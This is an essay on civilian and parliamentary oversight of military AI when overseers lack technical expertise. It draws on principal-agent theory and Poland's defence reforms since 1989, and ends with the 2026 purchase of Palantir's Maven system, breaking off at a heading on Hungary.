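# Civilian oversight of military AI where defence ministries and parliaments lack technical expertise

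## What overseeing military AI requires, and who holds the knowledge

Civilian oversight of the armed forces means that elected politicians, and the civilian officials who serve them in ministries and parliaments, scrutinise and direct the military. It ranges from the defence budget to the decision to go to war. Military AI is software that learns from data or reasons over it, and that armed forces use for targeting, autonomous vehicles, intelligence, planning or administration. A minister or member of parliament may have the legal power to decide whether an army buys such software and how the army may use it, but have no way to tell whether it works.

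Civilian overseers lacked military expertise before AI came into use. After 1989, the formerly communist states of Europe put elected civilians in charge of armies that hardly any civilian knew how to run. Those governments soon had formal control, meaning the legal power to decide. They were slower to gain effective control, which also requires the knowledge and staff to use that power.

### What the software does, and where civilians can step in

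DCAF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Defence Sector*, a 2025 briefing from the Geneva Centre for Security Sector Governance, lists uses ranging from drones that coordinate with one another to budget forecasts and staff schedules. Systems in service in 2026 are similarly varied. The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video and other reports on one screen and marks possible targets. The US military uses it, and NATO bought a version in 2025. On the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site, staff use commercial chatbots to draft and summarise documents. In Ukraine, some attack drones carry software that keeps them on target after jamming cuts the pilot's radio link.

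Suppose an army wants a program that picks out armoured vehicles in drone video. Civilians can intervene at six points in its life:

- Requirement: someone writes down which vehicles the program must recognise, in what weather, and with how many false identifications. Civilians can ask who chose the tolerable number of mistakes, and whether the army needs the thing at all.
- Contract: besides the price, this settles whether the state may inspect the model, try it on its own data, and change supplier later.
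- Testing: test and evaluation are the trials and analysis that show whether a system meets its requirements and is safe to use. Operational testing, in which ordinary users try it under realistic conditions, usually reveals more than the developer's own trials. How many trials make an error rate believable is a question for statisticians, but a layman can ask it.
- Approval for use: a minister or commander accepts the errors that remain and sets limits, such as where the program may operate and what a human must check.
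- Use: operators follow or overrule the program's suggestions, and somebody either keeps a record of this or doesn't.
- Updates: the supplier retrains the model on new footage.

Updates are the biggest difference between AI and the equipment for which ministries built their procedures. A howitzer stays the same after passing its trials, but retraining a model may make it better at identifying tanks and worse at identifying tractors. DCAF sensibly wants suppliers to test, evaluate and update their models regularly, but every update also reopens the question of whether the model is fit for use. If the contract does not give the ministry the right to test the model, the ministry will probably pay dearly to get that right later.

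### Three gaps in knowledge

An expertise asymmetry is a gap in knowledge that lets those being overseen decide what their overseers can find out or understand. Military AI involves three such gaps: officers know more than civilian officials, the ministry knows more than parliament, and the supplier knows more than the state.

The classic gap in expertise is between military officers and civilian officials. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, which introduces a set of studies of defence ministries in *The Journal of Strategic Studies*, describes ministers as usually lacking the knowledge to control the armed forces and depending on those same forces for information and advice. A ministry can employ many civilians and still have this gap. South Korea's does, but officers have controlling influence over its key policy bureaus. In India, civilians have held the leading posts for decades,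 yet Anit Mukherjee, who wrote the Indian study, judges the military to be "under strong, but uninformed bureaucratic control". Civilians do not need to know as much as officers, but according to the journal they need enough expertise and job security to hold their own in a discussion.

Parliaments have even less direct access to the facts. In *Ensuring Democratic Control of Armed Forces*, Lunn (2023) notes that most parliaments handle secrets on a "need to know" basis, and that the executive usually decides who needs to know. Governments also cite the secrecy rules of NATO and similar bodies, which in practice follow the standards of the most security-conscious member.

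The supplier's advantage is the newest of these, at least in its extent. A company that trained a model knows what data went into it, where it failed in the company's own trials and what the last update changed. DCAF warns that such models can be so opaque that no one can trace how a system reached a decision, including a decision about a target. With an older weapon, a minister could ask the general staff, the senior military body that plans for and directs the armed forces, and expect it to understand the equipment. But a general who knows far better than a minister what an artillery shell does may have no better idea than the minister why a neural network mistook a tractor for a tank. An official checking the army's advice may therefore find that it came from the supplier.

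The gaps also compound. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security Practitioners* (Blankshain, 2020) describes democratic control as nested delegation, in which the public delegates authority to a government, which delegates the use of force to the military. Buying software adds a company to the bottom of that chain. When a ministry gives parliament an accuracy figure, it may have passed through the company, the officers and the officials, who each have some reason to prefer a flattering one.

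### Agents who know more than their principals

Economists call this kind of relationship a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as an employer, engages an agent, cannot see everything the agent does, and knows that the agent has its own interests. The political scientist Peter Feaver applied the idea to politicians and soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003). *Agency Theory*, an essay on the book from the South African institute ACCORD, explains his theory as a strategic game. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and the military chooses whether to "work" or to "shirk" depending on how likely it thinks civilians are to notice shirking and then punish it.

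An army that works tirelessly for its own goals instead of the civilians' is shirking in this sense, and slanted advice can be shirking too. The essay compares the politician to a car owner who has to ask the mechanic what needs repairing, since an army has a similar incentive to exaggerate the cost of a mission it would rather avoid. For Feaver, working rather than shirking requires, among other things, that civilians make the key decisions in substance and choose which decisions to leave to the military. By that standard, officers who quietly settle the error rate of a targeting program as a technical detail are shirking, even if they pick a sensible number. He argues on democratic grounds that "civilians have the right to be wrong", regardless of who is cleverer.

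In the theory, moral hazard is the difficulty of getting an agent to do the job as the principal wants it done. Adverse selection is the earlier difficulty of choosing an agent when all the candidates have reason to look more diligent than they are. For Feaver, adverse selection mostly concerns the choice of senior officers. With AI, it also concerns the choice of supplier, since suppliers can use polished demonstrations to look better than they are.

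Civilians can respond by delegating less, by offering the military more autonomy as a reward for good conduct, by screening the people they promote, by relying on outsiders to raise complaints, by inspecting, or by taking authority back. They can back these measures with budget cuts, forced retirement, military justice, or a public rebuke. Unlike most principal-agent theorists, Feaver does not take such punishments for granted. They work only if the military accepts the civilians' right to punish it.

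The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* draws on Feaver to predict that the harder it is for civilians to monitor the military, the less intrusively they will do it. Lack of expertise makes monitoring harder. A ministry where nobody can read a test report will gain little from demanding them, and will probably stop. But lack of expertise is not the only obstacle. In a Chatham House study, de Waal reports that in 2009 Downing Street doubted the military need for reinforcements in Afghanistan but agreed to send them to prevent hostile press briefings by the military, a pressure that better-informed ministers would also have faced.

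Technology can also help civilians oversee the military. Coletta and Feaver (2006) argued in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age* that as monitoring improves and officers see their autonomy disappearing, tacit bargaining over how many resources the president commits to a crisis should increase. An AI system that logs each suggestion and each human reply could give civilians a fuller record of a decision than a headquarters diary, but someone on the civilian side has to be able to read the log.

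### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) draws the best-known distinction in the study of legislative oversight, between "police patrols" and "fire alarms". Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare define police patrols as active, direct and costly oversight, in which legislators look for problems themselves by reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings. The notes define fire alarms as a system in which legislators enable citizens and interest groups to monitor an agency for them, then wait for a complaint.

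A defence committee, the group of legislators who examine defence policy, spending and the armed forces, would be patrolling if it sent staff to trials of the drone-video program and asked for new error figures after every update. A real example of an alarm came in 2018, when several thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the Maven Smart System, and Google let the contract lapse. Legislators could learn from the letter that part of the industry thought the work was wrong, but not how often the software misread an image.

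Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's observation that members of Congress have little electoral incentive for oversight, which takes time and effort and brings little political reward, whereas a fire alarm grabs headlines. Congress may still do more oversight than this suggests. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, concludes from new data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier research had considered. But frequency does not show effectiveness, because a hearing would count even if nobody on the committee could follow the answers. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe one camp of scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, and another who see a great deal of oversight and assume that it is enough.

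Fire-alarm oversight also depends on people close enough to notice a problem and report it. In Feaver's military version, these people are think tanks, journalists, rival services and even conscripts, who can tell when a tank keeps breaking down. They can see much less of a program that ranks targets on a classified network. People on the receiving end of a strike may never learn that software proposed it, and they rarely vote in the country that carried it out. DCAF recommends protection for whistleblowers and platforms where citizens can report abuses, which should help with misconduct that an insider recognises as such. But nobody may notice that an error rate has crept up since the last update, and I see no substitute for patrols, meaning routine inspections by the overseers, for finding faults of that kind.

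The same reasoning applies to companies. *Addressing Agency Problems in Contracting Out Public Services* models a government and its vendor as principal and agent and finds, for civilian services, that the suitable form of monitoring depends on the service's political costs to politicians. Secret software carries few such costs until something goes publicly wrong, so politicians will be tempted to wait for an alarm, even though alarms are least reliable for this kind of software.

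### The expert problem

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) made the classic case for civilians staying out of such details. He proposed "objective control", in which civilians decide when and why to use force, and a professional officer corps plans and runs operations without interference and in return stays out of politics. Huntington thought isolation from party quarrels would make officers both neutral and good at their trade, which he called the management of violence, and so keep the military politically weak and militarily strong. The argument has some force for AI, because a legislator who sets the sensitivity of a sensor will probably set it badly, or set it to please somebody.

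The weak point of Huntington's model is the line it draws between military and political matters. Risa Brooks objects in *International Security* (2020) that Huntington assumes this line is easy to see, and that his model reduces advice to a transaction in which civilians supply goals and officers supply options. Her example is the 2009 review of strategy in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal pressed for more troops, and later explained that as a "technician" he needed them for his operational objectives, whatever the political constraints on the war. The historian Richard Kohn, whom *Agency Theory* quotes, adds that objective control may keep soldiers out of politics but reduce civilian control over military affairs. Eliot Cohen's counter-examples are Lincoln and Churchill, who involved themselves in operations and even tactics. Blankshain points out that Cohen picked cases that had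 turned out well, so they show that civilian intervention can help, but not how often it does.

Lunn recounts that during the Cuban missile crisis the American military wanted to stop Soviet ships at a line beyond the range of MiG fighters based in Cuba. This would have left the Soviet leadership less time to decide. The politicians wanted Moscow to have more time, and they overruled the military despite the greater risk to American forces. Where to put the line was a highly political decision, even though it looked technical. The same is true of choosing the confidence score at which a program labels a vehicle hostile.

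Huntington called the relation between experts and ministers the modern problem of civil-military relations. The Canadian scholar Douglas Bland took up this problem in *Jaká je nejvýhodnější strategie řízení sektoru obrany* (2002), an edited Czech version of a 1999 article. Bland argues that officers have an advantage partly because they know more, and partly because they carry out policy and interpret it as they do so. If a government took that role away, politicians would have to run the barracks and would bring party politics with them, while making an expert the minister would end civilian control. Bland concludes that even mature democracies cannot fully solve the problem and have to manage it continually.

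Bland advises ministers to take an active role. Ministers who ignore their experts become their own chiefs of staff and bear the responsibility for it, while deferring too readily leads them to serve institutional interests that may differ from the state's. He would leave technical matters to officers and hold them to results through clear responsibilities, milestones and strict spending rules. He recommends that ministers first receive a formal analysis of policy, money and technology, then debate the matter in a small closed council with a military, a scientific and an administrative expert. They should also encourage independent institutes and university researchers, with public money if necessary, so they can check the official advice against other sources.

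Bland acknowledges that outside experts answer to nobody if their advice turns out badly, and that insiders resent them. A Colonel Ginsburgh, who worked in the Pentagon in 1964, recalled that officers could accept an adverse decision made on non-military grounds, but found it extremely hard to accept one that a civilian had made on military grounds. AI makes the scientific seat on Bland's council more important and harder to fill, because many of the people who understand the models work for the firms that sell them.

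Lunn reaches a similar position by arguing from principle. He grants that much of doctrine, tactics and training belongs to the professionals, but argues that all of it must come under political scrutiny at some stage. If soldiers accept the primacy of politics, he says, politicians owe them "informed judgment" in return. This answers Huntington by placing a duty on civilians. Lunn thinks they can meet it if they have qualified staff and more than one source of information, because defence is not a "black art" open only to a small elite.

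### Control without competence after communism

Much of the theory available in 1989 came from countries that were leaving military dictatorship, so some scholars began by asking whether the armies of eastern Europe would seize power. David Betz, who studied the region's parliaments, called this the "no coup, no problem" approach, and it missed most of what mattered. Harangozó (2017) explains in *Fegyveres erők és a posztkommunista átmenet(ek)* that communist armies already obeyed civilians, namely the party. Political officers served in the units, the secret police watched them, parallel armed forces acted as a counterweight, and senior officers received seats in party bodies. Part of the Soviet leadership attempted a coup in August 1991, and some Yugoslav generals considered intervening, but in the Soviet Union's former satellites no army leadership tried to stop the change of regime.

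Party control had not taught national civilians to run a defence policy, however. In the satellite states, Harangozó notes, strategic decisions came from Moscow or the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and Soviet advisers had helped to organise the armies. Once that stopped, few civilians had any practice in the work. Lunn recalls that under Western urging most of these states rather quickly produced "civilians" for their ministries, and that most of the new civilians were former officers, partly because hardly anyone else had the expertise. Some new parliaments went to the other extreme and tried to micromanage their forces, even contributing to military doctrine, which Lunn attributes to suspicion of the military.

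Cottey, Edmunds and Forster gave the distinction its usual names about a decade after the collapse. First-generation reform creates the laws and institutions that place armies under elected civilians. Second-generation reform supplies the skills and administration that make those institutions work in defence policymaking, legislative oversight and public debate. They argued that by then the problem in most cases was no longer civilian control but state capacity. The remedy involves professionalisation, which means building a trained and lasting body of specialists, here including defence officials and parliamentary staff as well as officers. In these terms, a ministry's published principles for responsible AI are first-generation reform, while having officials who can tell a good test report from a bad one is second-generation reform.

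### What a parliament can use, and what each tool needs

DCAF's *Parliaments* holds that a legislature needs authority (the legal right to oversee), ability (the resources to do it) and attitude (the will to do it). Some parliaments have only the authority to approve a defence budget, others can reject it, others can amend it, and a few can write their own. Writing one requires the most expertise and institutional support. The usual oversight tools apply to military AI roughly as follows.

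| Tool | Use for military AI | Staff | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Set who may approve a system, and on what evidence | Legal drafters with technical advice | How the forces actually buy, use and update software |
| Budget | Refuse money, cut it or attach conditions | Analysts who can cost software over its life | Spending by programme, including updates |
| Questions | Put a minister's answer on record | Researchers who can spot an evasive reply | Enough to know that the programme exists |
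| Hearings | Examine officials, officers, suppliers and independent experts | Committee specialists who prepare members | Papers in advance; security clearance or closed sessions |
| Inquiries | Investigate a failure or a whole programme | Investigators and a technical adviser | Documents, system logs, site visits, testimony |
| Audit | Check whether the money bought what the contract promised | Auditors who understand software testing | Contracts, test results, records of each update |

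Countries combine these tools differently. Lunn puts the US Congress and the British Parliament at opposite ends of the range. Congress controls the defence budget in detail, while Parliament votes on defence spending as a single figure once a year and relies on committee reports and the National Audit Office for the rest. In the early 1990s many reformers in eastern Europe took Congress as their model, but they soon found that its powers came from a particular constitution and that using them required substantial resources for committee staff, experts and supporting organisations.

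Staff and information do not make legislators willing to oversee the military. Some two dozen Canadian troops died and well over a hundred were wounded on deployments in which Parliament, according to IRPP, a Canadian policy institute, for the most part took only an "ill-informed, casual interest". Party loyalty can stop even an interested committee. The political scientist Stephen Saideman told the Canadian news outlet CJME that one committee's Liberal chair basically prevented it from producing a report that would have criticised the defence minister.

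## Poland: a strong defence law and a weakly staffed parliament, 1989 to today

When Poland joined NATO in March 1999, its defence minister had clear legal authority over the generals. Establishing that authority had taken most of a decade and two public scandals. Parliament gained much less authority, and in 2026 Polish legislators were struggling to find out the terms on which the army was buying software that helps pick targets.

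The main source for the 1990s is *Politics of mimicry* (Betz 2002), a Glasgow doctoral thesis that compares Poland, Hungary, Russia and Ukraine between the end of the Warsaw Pact in July 1991 and NATO's enlargement in March 1999. Betz interviewed about 120 politicians, officers, defence analysts and journalists to study how each country made security policy, what civilians did inside its defence ministry, and how strong its oversight bodies were. Interviews suit this subject because documents rarely show whether anyone uses a legal power. But many of the judgements about Poland come from officials describing their own ministry in June 2000, and some rest on one person's word.

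### Two masters for the general staff

Poland's first elected governments inherited a defence ministry run by serving officers and a 1967 defence law. According to the political scientist Andrew Michta, on whom Betz draws heavily, that law was based on the assumption that the minister would be a high-ranking officer.

Admiral Piotr Kołodziejczyk became defence minister in July 1990. One of his two civilian deputies was Janusz Onyszkiewicz, a mathematician and an activist in Solidarity, the movement that had led the opposition to communist rule. The first civilian minister, Jan Parys, took office in January 1992 and lasted five months. He seems to have assumed that he could trust nobody in the Polish military, and he soon fell out with President Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's former leader, over who would choose the chief of the general staff.

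In April 1992 one of Wałęsa's security officials allegedly told General Tadeusz Wilecki that he was the president's favourite for chief of the general staff. Parys accused Wałęsa of usurping the minister's authority and of offering Wilecki the post in return for supporting a strong presidency. A parliamentary commission found the accusations unfounded and harmful to the state, and Parys had to resign. Wilecki got the post that August. He later said that the army had a "right to defend itself" against civilians.

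The interim constitution of October 1992, known as the Little Constitution, made matters worse by giving the president "general supervision" over the country's security while also making the government responsible for ensuring it. The prime minister was to propose a defence minister "after consultation" with the president. In 1994 Prime Minister Waldemar Pawlak accepted Wałęsa's demand to choose the defence, foreign and interior ministers, a new interpretation of the unchanged text that left three ministries partly outside the prime minister's authority.

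Wałęsa mainly wanted to keep the former communists, who won the parliamentary elections of 1993, away from the army, and he preferred that nobody control it if he could not. In early 1995 he told the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, that "military people should run the military". When the general staff disliked an order from the minister, it could appeal to the president. A Polish press article from that year, which Betz quotes, concluded that the military had won an independence unknown elsewhere in Central Europe by playing the minister and the president off against each other.

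Onyszkiewicz, minister from 1992 to 1993, had tried to close this gap with new internal regulations. They placed the general staff under the minister and divided the ministry into the minister's office, a mixed civilian and military administration, and the general staff. He issued them in September 1993, just as his government lost the election. Kołodziejczyk returned as minister, suspended them in November, and handed military education back to the general staff. A lasting settlement needed a statute because each new minister could suspend the regulations of the last.

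In June 1994 Kołodziejczyk opened a NATO seminar in Warsaw on civilian and democratic control of the armed forces. The Akademia Obrony Narodowej published the seminar's papers as *Cywilna i demokratyczna kontrola sił zbrojnych* (1994). On 30 September he had lunch with Wałęsa and the country's senior commanders at the Drawsko training ground. Wałęsa announced that the commanders had lost confidence in the minister. In front of Kołodziejczyk, he asked the officers, including Wilecki, one by one whether the minister should go. He also said he wanted a minister who would help him exercise the president's powers over defence.

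A special Sejm committee criticised everyone who had been at the table and recommended disciplining the generals and reasserting civilian control. Wałęsa dismissed Kołodziejczyk instead. According to Betz's list of ministers, the next head of the ministry was Jerzy Milewski, the security official who had allegedly sounded out Wilecki in 1992.

The officers in the Drawsko affair had a civilian's permission for everything they did, so it was not a coup. In Feaver's terms, one civilian principal had invited the military agents to vote on another. The affair also shows how little a parliamentary inquiry can achieve on its own. The Sejm committee found out what had happened and said who should answer for it, but the president ignored the committee.

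### What the 1995 law and the 1997 constitution changed

The Sejm passed a law on the office of the defence minister in June 1995, and Wałęsa vetoed it. He lost the presidential election that November to Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former communist who was willing to work with the Sejm. The law carries the date 14 December 1995, and Kwaśniewski signed it in January 1996. A new constitution followed in April 1997. As Betz describes them, these texts and the reorganisation that followed changed the distribution of power as follows:

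- Orders: under the old rules the minister could command troops only through the chief of the general staff. Now the minister's decisions had the force of military orders for everyone on active service, including the chief.
- The chief of the general staff: he became a deputy minister who answered to the minister and not to the president.
- The general staff: it became a branch of the ministry, responsible for planning and advice. The two bodies together had contained 52 organisational units, and the reform cut these to 34.
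- Education and intelligence: both came under the minister. The change in intelligence was slow to go deep, since according to *Transition and Continuity* Poland did not reorganise its Soviet-style military intelligence until 2006.
- The field army: in April 1997 a new Land Forces Command took over most of the troops. It reported directly to the minister, so he could now bypass the chief of the general staff.
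- The president: under the constitution he commands the forces in peacetime "through the minister of national defence". He also lost the free choice of the three security ministers that Pawlak had conceded.

The last point ended the double chain of authority. A general who disagreed with the minister's decision could still complain to the president, but the president now had to issue any order through the minister.

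The law also depended on the president's support. On 10 March 1997 Kwaśniewski dismissed Wilecki and linked the decision to Poland's bid for NATO membership, as RFE/RL (1997) reported. Hours earlier, Wilecki had said on the radio that the government was using the secret service to spy on the army. Subordinating the general staff to the minister would have been much harder with Wilecki still in charge of it, and removing him required the president's signature.

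The prospect of joining NATO gave all sides a reason to agree. The alliance's Partnership for Peace, launched in January 1994, listed democratic control of defence ministries among its aims, and Simon (1995), in *Central European Civil-Military Relations and NATO Expansion*, describes active participation as necessary but not sufficient for membership. *Transition and Continuity* attributes Poland's transition more to the wish of politicians and generals to join NATO than to domestic developments. That wish seems to explain the timing, but it cannot explain the content of the law, which Onyszkiewicz had largely worked out in his 1993 regulations.

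Onyszkiewicz returned as minister in October 1997, this time with a statute that supported his authority. He had worked on defence since 1990, as deputy minister and then as minister, and the general staff had escaped his first attempt at reform. Betz credits the Polish success to the combination of legal powers and a minister with "intellectual expertise in defence", and Michta reports that civilians and officers alike praised him. It's hard to say how much his knowledge contributed, because by 1997 the president and the new chief of the general staff also favoured reform, and the NATO timetable added pressure for it. But his knowledge had at least one effect independent of these factors. He had designed the ministry he was now running, so officers could not easily tell him that it had to work differently.

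The reform may also have gone too far. Michta worried that the minister's authority now reached down to a very low operational level, and that Poles had taken civilian control to mean civilian command. But the legal question of who controls the military has stayed settled. Polskie Radio reported that deputy minister Cezary Tomczyk said "civilian control of the military lies with the defence minister in Poland" during a recent quarrel over the treatment of a Polish general who had served as attaché in Washington.

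### The specialists the law could not supply

A law that places generals below a minister does not supply the civilians the minister needs to judge their advice. The ministry's personnel department told Betz in June 2000 that civilians made up 33.5% of the ministry's staff and held 45 of some 325 top management posts, or about 14%. Another interviewee put the civilian share of "real decision making posts" below 5%. Betz considers the 14% and 5% estimates only slightly at odds, but one is nearly three times the other. Both may be right, since a civilian can hold a senior title without deciding much. The 33.5% figure is the least informative of the three because it covers all civilian staff, from typists to budget analysts.

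Low pay was one obstacle to recruitment. A ministry official told Betz that salaries there were a half or a third of what people could earn outside, so the ministry could attract students but not experienced specialists. Officials called the few it had "raisins in bread". Within the ministry, military pay was 1.6 to 1.7 times civilian pay. In 1998 the ministry employed no graduates of the National School of Public Administration, the main source of recruits for the Polish civil service.

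Hostility from officers was another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one than it looked. One Warsaw interviewee blamed the personnel rules, which had been written for officers and covered everything from salaries to foreign postings. Civilians who joined did not fit into the system and had no clear path to promotion. If he was right, much of the problem was administrative and could have been fixed by changing those rules, but not by a constitution.

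Turnover was also very high. Between 1990 and 1998 Poland had over 25 ministers and deputy ministers of defence, most of them openly partisan. Officers came to expect civilians to leave before learning the job. Civilians often did, which gave the general staff a respectable reason to keep planning to itself.

Western help did little to close the gap. Partnership for Peace concentrated on exercises, equipment standards and command systems, so officers learned NATO's methods quickly while civilians got few places on courses abroad. The University of Warsaw opened a national security faculty with the ministry and the National Security Bureau in 1995. The National Defence Academy offered civilians, including members of the Sejm's defence committee, a course lasting from five to seventy hours. Some of its instructors thought the course gave only a very general overview, and it was aimed more at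 local officials than at legislators.

Parliament was worse off than the ministry. A year after Poland joined NATO, the Sejm's defence committee had a secretariat of four people. Three did clerical and administrative work, and the fourth, a retired general, was the only adviser. The Sejm also had a research department of about seventy people, but only four worked in its foreign affairs section, and only one of them covered defence.

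Between a third and a half of the committee's members had a defence background or at least wanted to acquire one, and they included former ministers such as Onyszkiewicz. The rest of the Sejm left defence to this small group. Parliaments commonly divide their work this way, and it would have been reasonable here if the group had had staff. But a former minister knows best how the ministry worked when he ran it, and one retired general can do little to check the advice of serving generals.

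The 1995 law arguably widened the gap, because it added considerably to the minister's powers but did nothing to strengthen the legislature that was supposed to oversee him. Michta asked whether the army, now firmly under civilian control, might become merely a "bureaucratic extension of the government".

### What the committee did with the budget

The defence committee was most effective at overseeing the budget. An official in the ministry's budget department told Betz that each September the ministry gave the committee about a hundred pages of detail on the draft budget. Service chiefs, commanders and officials then had to appear and explain the figures and the assumptions behind them. The committee sent its findings to the public spending committee, which presented the whole government's spending plan to parliament, and the process ended in December. The official called the defence committee's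 members "tough guys". An official at the National Security Bureau and the head of the ministry's legal department also thought the committee fairly effective.

None of these three witnesses worked for parliament, and the two from the ministry were describing the committee that oversaw them. The legal director said he did not know how the committee could have more control, but an official might say that whether the committee asked hard questions or caused him no difficulty.

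Budget scrutiny should still have worked better than the rest. The president could not veto the budget, only sign it or send it to the constitutional tribunal, so this was one area of defence where the Sejm did not have to compete with him. The committee also had help from the state audit office (NIK), which checked spending afterwards. With that help, parliament could check whether the ministry spent its money lawfully, and it kept reasonable control over large equipment purchases. It sometimes uncovered abuses, and one interviewee called this "control through scandal".

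The committee was much weaker at scrutinising what the money was for. Military personnel set the spending priorities, drafted the budget and estimated the costs, and the Sejm lacked the expertise to challenge their reasoning seriously or propose an alternative. It could establish that the army had bought the tanks it said it would buy at the price it had given, but not whether the army needed them. This gap matters more with software, because an auditor can check a tank purchase by counting the tanks but can learn almost nothing about what a targeting program does from its invoice.

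### Military AI: where the expertise sits

Poland's current programme begins with *Resortowa strategia sztucznej inteligencji do roku 2039* (2024), the defence ministry's AI strategy, which includes a chapter on how ready the ministry is to adopt the technology. On 3 March 2025 the minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, announced an AI Implementation Centre. He called the next five years crucial, according to 300polityka's *Kosiniak-Kamysz zapowiada stworzenie Centrum Implementacji Sztucznej Inteligencji* (2025).

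The centre belongs to the army's cyber command. According to the defence news service Altair, its tasks include getting AI projects developed, delivered and scaled up quickly, working with industry and universities, and checking whether commercial products suit military use. The last task is the closest thing to a testing role that the ministry has described in public. It fits poorly with the first, because a unit that has to deliver AI quickly has a reason to find products suitable. The centre's place in the cyber command also means that the ministry's main AI expertise is in the military, so a civilian minister who wants to check what the general staff says about an AI system will probably end up asking other soldiers.

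Members of the Sejm have learned some of this through written questions. In an April 2025 letter, the ministry's state secretary, Bejda (2025), told one member that the ministry used AI to analyse drone imagery, translate and transcribe speech, find suspicious passages in source code and detect cyber attacks. He wrote that none of these systems processed citizens' data. He also described staff training, including workshops on the risks of AI. He did not explain in the letter who tests the systems, how often they make mistakes or what happens when they do.

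In a second letter that July, Bejda (2025) replied to a member who had asked about linking satellites, drones and AI with Polish technology. The letter describes GEOINT, a system already in use that automatically receives and analyses data from drones and displays the results on a map. It also names the institutes and companies involved. Anyone reading the two letters would learn that Poland has military AI and roughly what it is for, which is the first thing an overseer needs to know, but not whether any of it works.

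On 20 November 2025 Tomczyk told the defence committee that the ministry aimed to spend at least 15 billion zlotys, about $3.5 billion, on drones and anti-drone systems over three years, according to Defense News' *Awash with defense cash, Poland rolls out red carpet for US tech* (2025). Sometimes even the buyer does not yet know what the state will get for such sums. The state-owned arms group PGZ has agreed to build the Barracuda-500M, an autonomous cruise missile from the American company Anduril, in Poland. In November 2025 PGZ told Janes that the missile's technical specifications "are yet to be determined". Until they are set, legislators cannot check test results against them.

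### Buying Maven

The clearest recent case is the purchase of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which will run in Poland under the name Saturn. The dealings began in 2024, when the cyber command and Palantir signed a cooperation memorandum. They also signed a confidentiality agreement, which became public only in October 2026 through press reports such as Money.pl's *MON podpisał tajną umowę z Palantirem. Media ujawniły szczegóły* (2026). An activist who follows the company says free trials took place the same year.

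On 27 October 2025 Kosiniak-Kamysz and Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, signed a letter of intent. The minister called the company "the absolute leader in data management", the Polish news agency PAP reported in *Poland's defence ministry signs letter of intent with American Palantir Technologies INC*. By saying this in public a year before the contract, he made it harder for his own evaluators to disagree.

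In August 2026 Daria Gosek-Popiołek, a member of the Sejm for the Left, asked the ministry about the terms of the cooperation, the safety and storage of the data, and the alternatives. One alternative was DataWalk, a Wrocław company that advertises its software as a replacement for Palantir's and already had agreements with the ministry. These were good questions, and she did not need to be an engineer to ask them. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajna umowa MON z amerykańskim gigantem AI?* (2026), Bejda replied in mid-September that the letter of intent was not binding and did not commit the ministry to any partner, and that no binding contract existed.

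The ministry's answer may have been correct, but it signed a binding contract about ten weeks later. Meanwhile, according to *Palantir* (Gielewska, Flis and Pawłowska, 2026), the company's people in Poland met President Karol Nawrocki in New York and told him that a contract with the ministry might be only weeks away. The president thus learned the likely timing from the supplier, while a legislator who had formally asked the ministry about the deal received an answer about the legal status of a letter.

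In September the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, who is also a deputy prime minister, asked Kosiniak-Kamysz for an audit of the operational, legal and technical risks, especially who would control the army's data. Rzeczpospolita found that by 5 November his ministry had no information about what the defence ministry was doing in response. The commissioner for human rights had not received an answer to a letter sent in October either. On 5 November activists and members of three parties, including the senior governing party, Civic Coalition, held a press conference near the Sejm to demand an independent public audit before any deal was signed, and a debate in the Sejm. Gazeta.pl's *Poważne obawy ws. współpracy MON z Palantirem* quotes Franciszek Sterczewski, a Civic Coalition legislator, comparing the deal to handing another state the keys to one's house.

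The ministry signed the contract with Palantir on 27 November. It runs for five years and costs $300 million, according to Warsaw Business Journal's *Ministry of Defense happy with purchase of AI from Palantir* (2026). The defence journalist Świerczyński (2026) wrote in *Czar czy czort?* that no military order had met such distrust and protest in a long time. Supporters of the deal disagreed, and a headline summary in Interia Biznes' *"Historyczna" umowa MON z Palantirem podpisana* quotes the claim that no contract had ever been analysed more.

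The public account of that analysis comes from *Polska Zbrojna*, a news service whose publisher belongs to the defence ministry. Rzeczpospolita's *Polskie wojsko kupuje amerykański system. MON zdecydował* (2026) repeats it in detail. The special services checked the system first, then the general staff and its subordinate commands analysed it, and finally the cyber command did. They considered what the armed forces needed, whether the software would work with NATO's headquarters, and how to secure it. The state's legal office approved the contract. The ministry says Polish forces will fully control access to the system and its data.

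This is a serious list of checks, and buying the same system as the alliance has obvious advantages for a country that expects to fight alongside it. But every body on the list belongs to the executive, and the technical judgement came from the military. The cyber command, which had the final say, had also been Palantir's partner since 2024. A buyer has to work with a supplier to learn about its product, so the partnership did not necessarily distort the result, but it is a reason to want a second opinion. The account also contains nothing about operational testing, error rates, trial results or who will test the model after each update.

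The ministry could reasonably reply that publishing such figures would help Russia, but that objection does not apply to showing the results to a parliamentary committee in closed session. The committee would need someone who could interpret them. Betz's count of one adviser and one researcher is a quarter of a century old, and the Sejm may well employ more people now. Legislators who lack independent advice can turn to industry instead. Gielewska and colleagues report that a man from Palantir advises a member of the Sejm's special services committee.

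Price is also a poor guide to what deserves attention. Saturn's $300 million over five years is less than a tenth of what Tomczyk told the defence committee he would spend on drones and anti-drone systems in three years, so a committee that reviewed the largest items first would reach this contract late.

News coverage of the purchase mentions no defence committee session on Palantir and no audit by NIK, and no public record has turned up of either body asking how the ministry tests its AI systems. This is only weak evidence that they failed to ask. The committee may have discussed the contract in private, its transcripts and NIK's reports may contain questions that no journalist reported, and auditors do not normally examine a contract before any money has been spent.

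## Hungary: civilian posts without civilian influence

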